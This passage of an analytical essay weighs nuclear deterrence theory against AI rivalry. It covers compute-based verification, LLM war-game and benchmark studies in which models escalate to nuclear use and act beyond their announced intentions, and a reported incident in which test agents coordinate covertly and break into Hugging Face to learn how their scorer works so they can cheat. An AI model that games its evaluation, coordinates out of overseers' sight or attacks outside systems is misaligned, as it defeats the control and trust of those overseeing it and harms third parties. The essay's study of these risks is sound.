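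Nuclear institutions do have experience with private owners, since private utilities own many of the reactors in the civilian programmes that the IAEA inspects. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguish these inspections from arms control verification, which checks whether states are keeping a bargain with each other. People in AI often confuse the two. A treaty on AI might need both, with each government first binding its own companies by law. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that this domestic work is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. On that view, private ownership adds a step to any bargain between states but does not make one impossible.

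### What rivals can see

Schelling's commitments and limits work only if a rival can see them. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts two surprises. In 1949 British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked markets and policymakers by releasing R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. The essay argues that anything like the paper filters is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence, and that everyone is unlikely to recognise it when it comes.

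The contrast is slightly overstated, because nuclear progress was hidden too. The filters showed that a bomb had gone off but gave no warning, and American analysts had expected the first Soviet test several years later. Still, building a bomb had an unmistakable final step, which AI development may lack.

Arnold argues that MAIM needs warning before that final step, and that states are unlikely to get it. Rivals can count chips and data centres, but R1 owed much of its success to better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Development is also spread over many companies and sites. And spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its work, so monitoring may itself provoke a crisis.

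Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and take it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that really was one. The first mistake is especially likely when threats are rare. Suppose there are 200 large AI projects and 10 of them are bids for dominance. An agency that spots 80 per cent of those 10, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 190, will raise 27 alarms, of which 19 are false. These numbers are invented, but an agency would have to be very accurate for most of its alarms to be real.

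Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that such dangers come from the race itself, and they also argue that deterrence could make rivals' progress easier to see. Governments could check where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres, but Hendrycks and Khoja think they will not hurry to do so without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage provides. Until those measures exist, though, MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that has promised sabotage may have to act on a bad estimate of its rival's progress.

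Cold War governments argued over this sort of uncertainty for years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the situation in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks.

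This apparent failure is what Schelling's theory would lead one to expect, because the negotiators retreated to a limit that each side could observe for itself. The two sides later did better, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology also set limits.

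Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. The records that would reassure Beijing might also reveal how an American company trains its models. Disclosing less would leave Beijing with more doubt. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets. Schelling worried about the same tradeoff in missile inspections.

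Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control has useful methods for thinking about evidence and intrusion, but some nuclear agreements also depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally exposed. A country that expects its AI lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning. Inspections cannot create a shared interest if the rivals have none, and Schelling's theory also assumes that they have one.

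The most hopeful proposal is to monitor AI chips. Mauricio Baker made the case for this in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), after studying where nuclear verification had succeeded and failed. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker thought the difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before, provided states focused on hardware and developed the technical methods early enough.

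In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had required developers to report training runs above that figure. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed some of the models it most needed to cover. A lower threshold would cover them, but also many more projects that pose no threat, and it would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

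Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind these models had typically been too high. This weakens Baker's case less, because those estimates came from people without access to the companies' records, which inspectors would have. Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting chips could therefore give a rival a fair idea of what a country can do, but a poor idea of which project to worry about.

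### What the comparison is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them do not depend on AI being much like the bomb. Some use concepts such as deterrence and stability to describe where the two rivalries differ. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A proposal that froze one country's lead in AI might be rejected for the same reason. The philosopher Toby Ord cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to warn that a laboratory should not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work. Other works use the Baruch Plan and similar schemes to show that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive technology, so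 equally bold ideas about AI deserve a hearing.

This is a good reason to read Schelling, whose terms help to explain why an unseen limit fails, or why a government that cannot control its companies makes weak promises, whether or not AI models resemble missiles. But it does not justify predicting that MAIM would be as stable as MAD, or modelling inspections of AI companies on the IAEA's, since both depend on the similarities that critics dispute. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. Gibbons objects that the phrase "Manhattan Project" steers policy, and a government that describes its AI programme that way may start a race without intending to.

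Even if rivalry over AI closely resembled the nuclear rivalry, there has been only one nuclear age to learn from. Hatz notes that several of the reviewed works acknowledge this, and that history cannot be rerun with one thing changed. The Cold War shows that two hostile governments can limit their weapons without trusting each other and refrain from using them for decades, but a single case cannot show how likely that outcome was. Pruet and colleagues attribute part of it to "a great degree of luck". If they are right, the same arrangements could fail next time, even between rivals with the same weapons as in the Cold War.

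## Experiments and incidents: AI systems as strategic actors

Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own. In the Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman points out that even a doomsday device, which people feared might go off by accident, was "a rudimentary object". Governments keep nuclear weapons safe by controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command. With advanced AI, they may also have to control a system that can outwit its builders.

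How much this undermines Schelling's theory depends on the AI system's role. If the system only advises, the government still makes its own decisions and commitments. But bad advice can mislead leaders about their rival, for example by persuading them that a real threat is a bluff. That raises the risk of a disaster nobody chose, even if no one has handed control to the AI.

A government that lets an AI system decide when to retaliate binds itself much more tightly. If the rival knows about the arrangement and what would trigger it, the threat becomes more believable, because no leader can back down at the last moment. The arrangement also raises the risk of an accident and makes the government's promises less believable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two states sign an arms control agreement while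 each relies on its own AI model to help make decisions. Nobody has a way to verify that an advanced model will not escalate disastrously, so each state would have reason to doubt the agreement even if it trusted the other government.

An AI system that pursues goals its owner did not choose is a player in its own right. Its owner's promises do not bind it, and a rival may have no threat that would influence it. Settling the dispute between the rival governments may not reduce the danger either, since the dispute did not cause it.

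### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most detailed experiment, Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, takes its name from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. In it, three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional superpowers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and a standoff like the one over Berlin. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

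On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight were concessions. Any nuclear-level action, even an alert, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side whose action had escalated knew that it was an accident.

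| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(Wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This may slightly overstate how often a side used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above that level are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war, which is close to how Schelling thought a general war might start. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly.

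The models reasoned about credibility as Schelling expected. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, when Gemini was expecting a conventional attack.

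Their threats, however, seldom made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable follow-up, and after only 18 per cent of those at the tactical nuclear threshold. A separate count in the appendix is lower still, with 4 retreats after 28 actions at or above that threshold. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") did about as well as nuclear actions in general, with opponents de-escalating after 77 of 285. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred.

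That conclusion is too strong because it treats retreat as the test of deterrence. A threat meant to keep an opponent from going further succeeds if the opponent stays put, but Payne's count of explicit threats groups opponents who stayed put with those who escalated. The figures are therefore better evidence about compellence, which Schelling expected to be difficult, than about deterrence.

The game's rules also discouraged restraint. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. This removed the second-strike capability on which MAD depends. Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came in a scenario in which players were told that the side striking first would probably survive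 and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Schelling's own model of surprise attack predicts instability under those conditions, whether the players are humans or AI systems.

Believable threats did not always prevent escalation, which is a more awkward result for deterrence theory. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, equally credible to each other, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games in different scenarios, so they can't show what made the difference. But they fit Schelling's point that a threat has to come with a believable promise of restraint, which Claude's habit of going further than it announced would have undermined.

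### Whether anyone would hand over the decision

Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks such experiments focus on the wrong danger. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, he argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. A US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer's main reason is that political leaders don't give away the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so than elected ones. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

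He is more worried that AI will raise the chance that people start a war. It could fuel an arms race, lead governments to misjudge one another, and guide weapons that leave leaders only minutes to respond.

Singer's argument is a good reason not to expect full delegation soon, though it may not hold for every nuclear state. Rehman notes that Russia has reportedly kept a semi-automated system for retaliation, and that North Korea said in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would bring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The argument is weaker against the use of AI as an adviser. Singer thinks leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement, but advice can shape that judgement, and his own worry about miscalculation partly depends on people trusting AI too much. He also leaves out systems that act without anyone delegating the decision to them.

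A simulated game can show that a model is capable of deception or nuclear escalation under particular instructions, which is enough to refute a claim that the model is always cautious. It can't show how often a deployed system would behave this way with different instructions and human supervision, and it is even weaker evidence of what a government would do with the model's advice. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on many of the findings. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, and they since have.

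### The same model in different tests

Two studies from August 2026 tested some newer models, though neither repeated Payne's game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 nuclear crises and to answer other questions about nuclear policy. In its answers on the crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and making nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time.

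In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that the country's leadership expected to win. When the country was already winning and had no need to attack, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, Touchent also told Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

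GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It was the most passive player in Payne's games without deadlines, it almost never recommended a nuclear strike in the crises that Jensen and colleagues wrote, and it launched in all of Touchent's English runs. Payne says the models have strategic personalities but stresses that these depend heavily on context. The differences across the studies suggest that context may matter more than personality, and that no single rate of nuclear use can describe "AI" in general.

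Inconsistent advice from AI models is a problem for commitment, because a rival must be able to predict what will trigger the threatened action. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Even a rival with its own copy of the model could not be sure what it would advise. Unpredictability can strengthen a threat that leaves something to chance, but a government that wants to raise the risk a little needs some idea of how much it is raising it.

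### How people answered a similar question

None of these three studies put the same scenarios to people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that did use human participants, but in a different kind of crisis. In six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants advised the American president after learning that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

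Participants' advice depended heavily on whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

This does not prove that people are more cautious than machines, because the participants were discussing policy and had no opponent who gained territory whenever they held back. But some of them looked for a compromise, which no model in Payne's games ever offered. The exercises also support a central part of Schelling's theory, since the perceived gain from going first made people more willing to take risks.

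### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

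The agents behaved strategically in some respects. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Their goal also differed from OpenAI's, since they sought a passing score and OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks. But a player in Schelling's sense also responds to threats and promises, and nobody tried bargaining with these agents. They also do not seem to have viewed themselves as opponents of the people in charge. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

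The break-in was a failure of control. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report does not establish how much of the failure was due to those safeguards and how much to the agents' persistence. Their findings still show that AI systems can coordinate an attack on an outside organisation without any person ordering it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in "a major warning shot".

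If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese AI company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American laboratory. Under MAIM, governments should expect such intrusions as an early stage of sabotage. Washington could truthfully have said that it had not ordered the intrusion, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe it.

### Automation as a commitment

Schelling's defenders can reply that he already allowed for imperfect control and delegated authority. He also described how a driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A government could give up control in the same way by automating a nuclear launch.

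The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Moscow kept the system largely secret during the Cold War, so it could ensure retaliation but do little to deter an attack.

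Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a threat to automate nuclear launch would frighten people. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help, and they varied the wording of the threat. All three surveys gave some evidence, which they call "somewhat inconsistent", that an explicit nuclear threat was more credible or more effective when a machine would carry it out. Members of the public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

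*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) restates the result more firmly and warns that a state such as Russia might automate its launch system to coerce others. A survey cannot show that a real cabinet would give in. Even so, the reasoning is Schelling's, and it implies that a government might want less control over its weapons for strategic reasons. Singer's argument about the vanity of leaders does not rule this out.

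The machine in these surveys works as a commitment because it has no aims of its own. It launches if the rival crosses a line and, accidents aside, does nothing otherwise. A system with its own aims might attack a rival that had complied, or fail to attack one that had not, so its owner could not make either the threat of attack or the promise of restraint believable.

A misaligned AI system would also change the kind of chance involved. In Schelling's example of the rowing boat, both passengers become safer as soon as the one rocking it sits down. Two governments that reach a settlement can likewise take their forces off alert. A misaligned system might continue to act dangerously after such a settlement and, unlike faulty machinery, might look for ways around new safeguards. Treating it as one more source of accidents would therefore underestimate the danger.

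Schelling's general theory is more useful here than nuclear doctrine. If researchers could establish what an AI system wanted and what it would give up to get it, the theory could treat the system as a third player. The two governments would then share a strong interest in containing it while remaining rivals. MAD has no comparable way to include an AI system, because the threat of destroying a country deters a government that wants the country to survive, and an AI system in that country might not care whether it survives.
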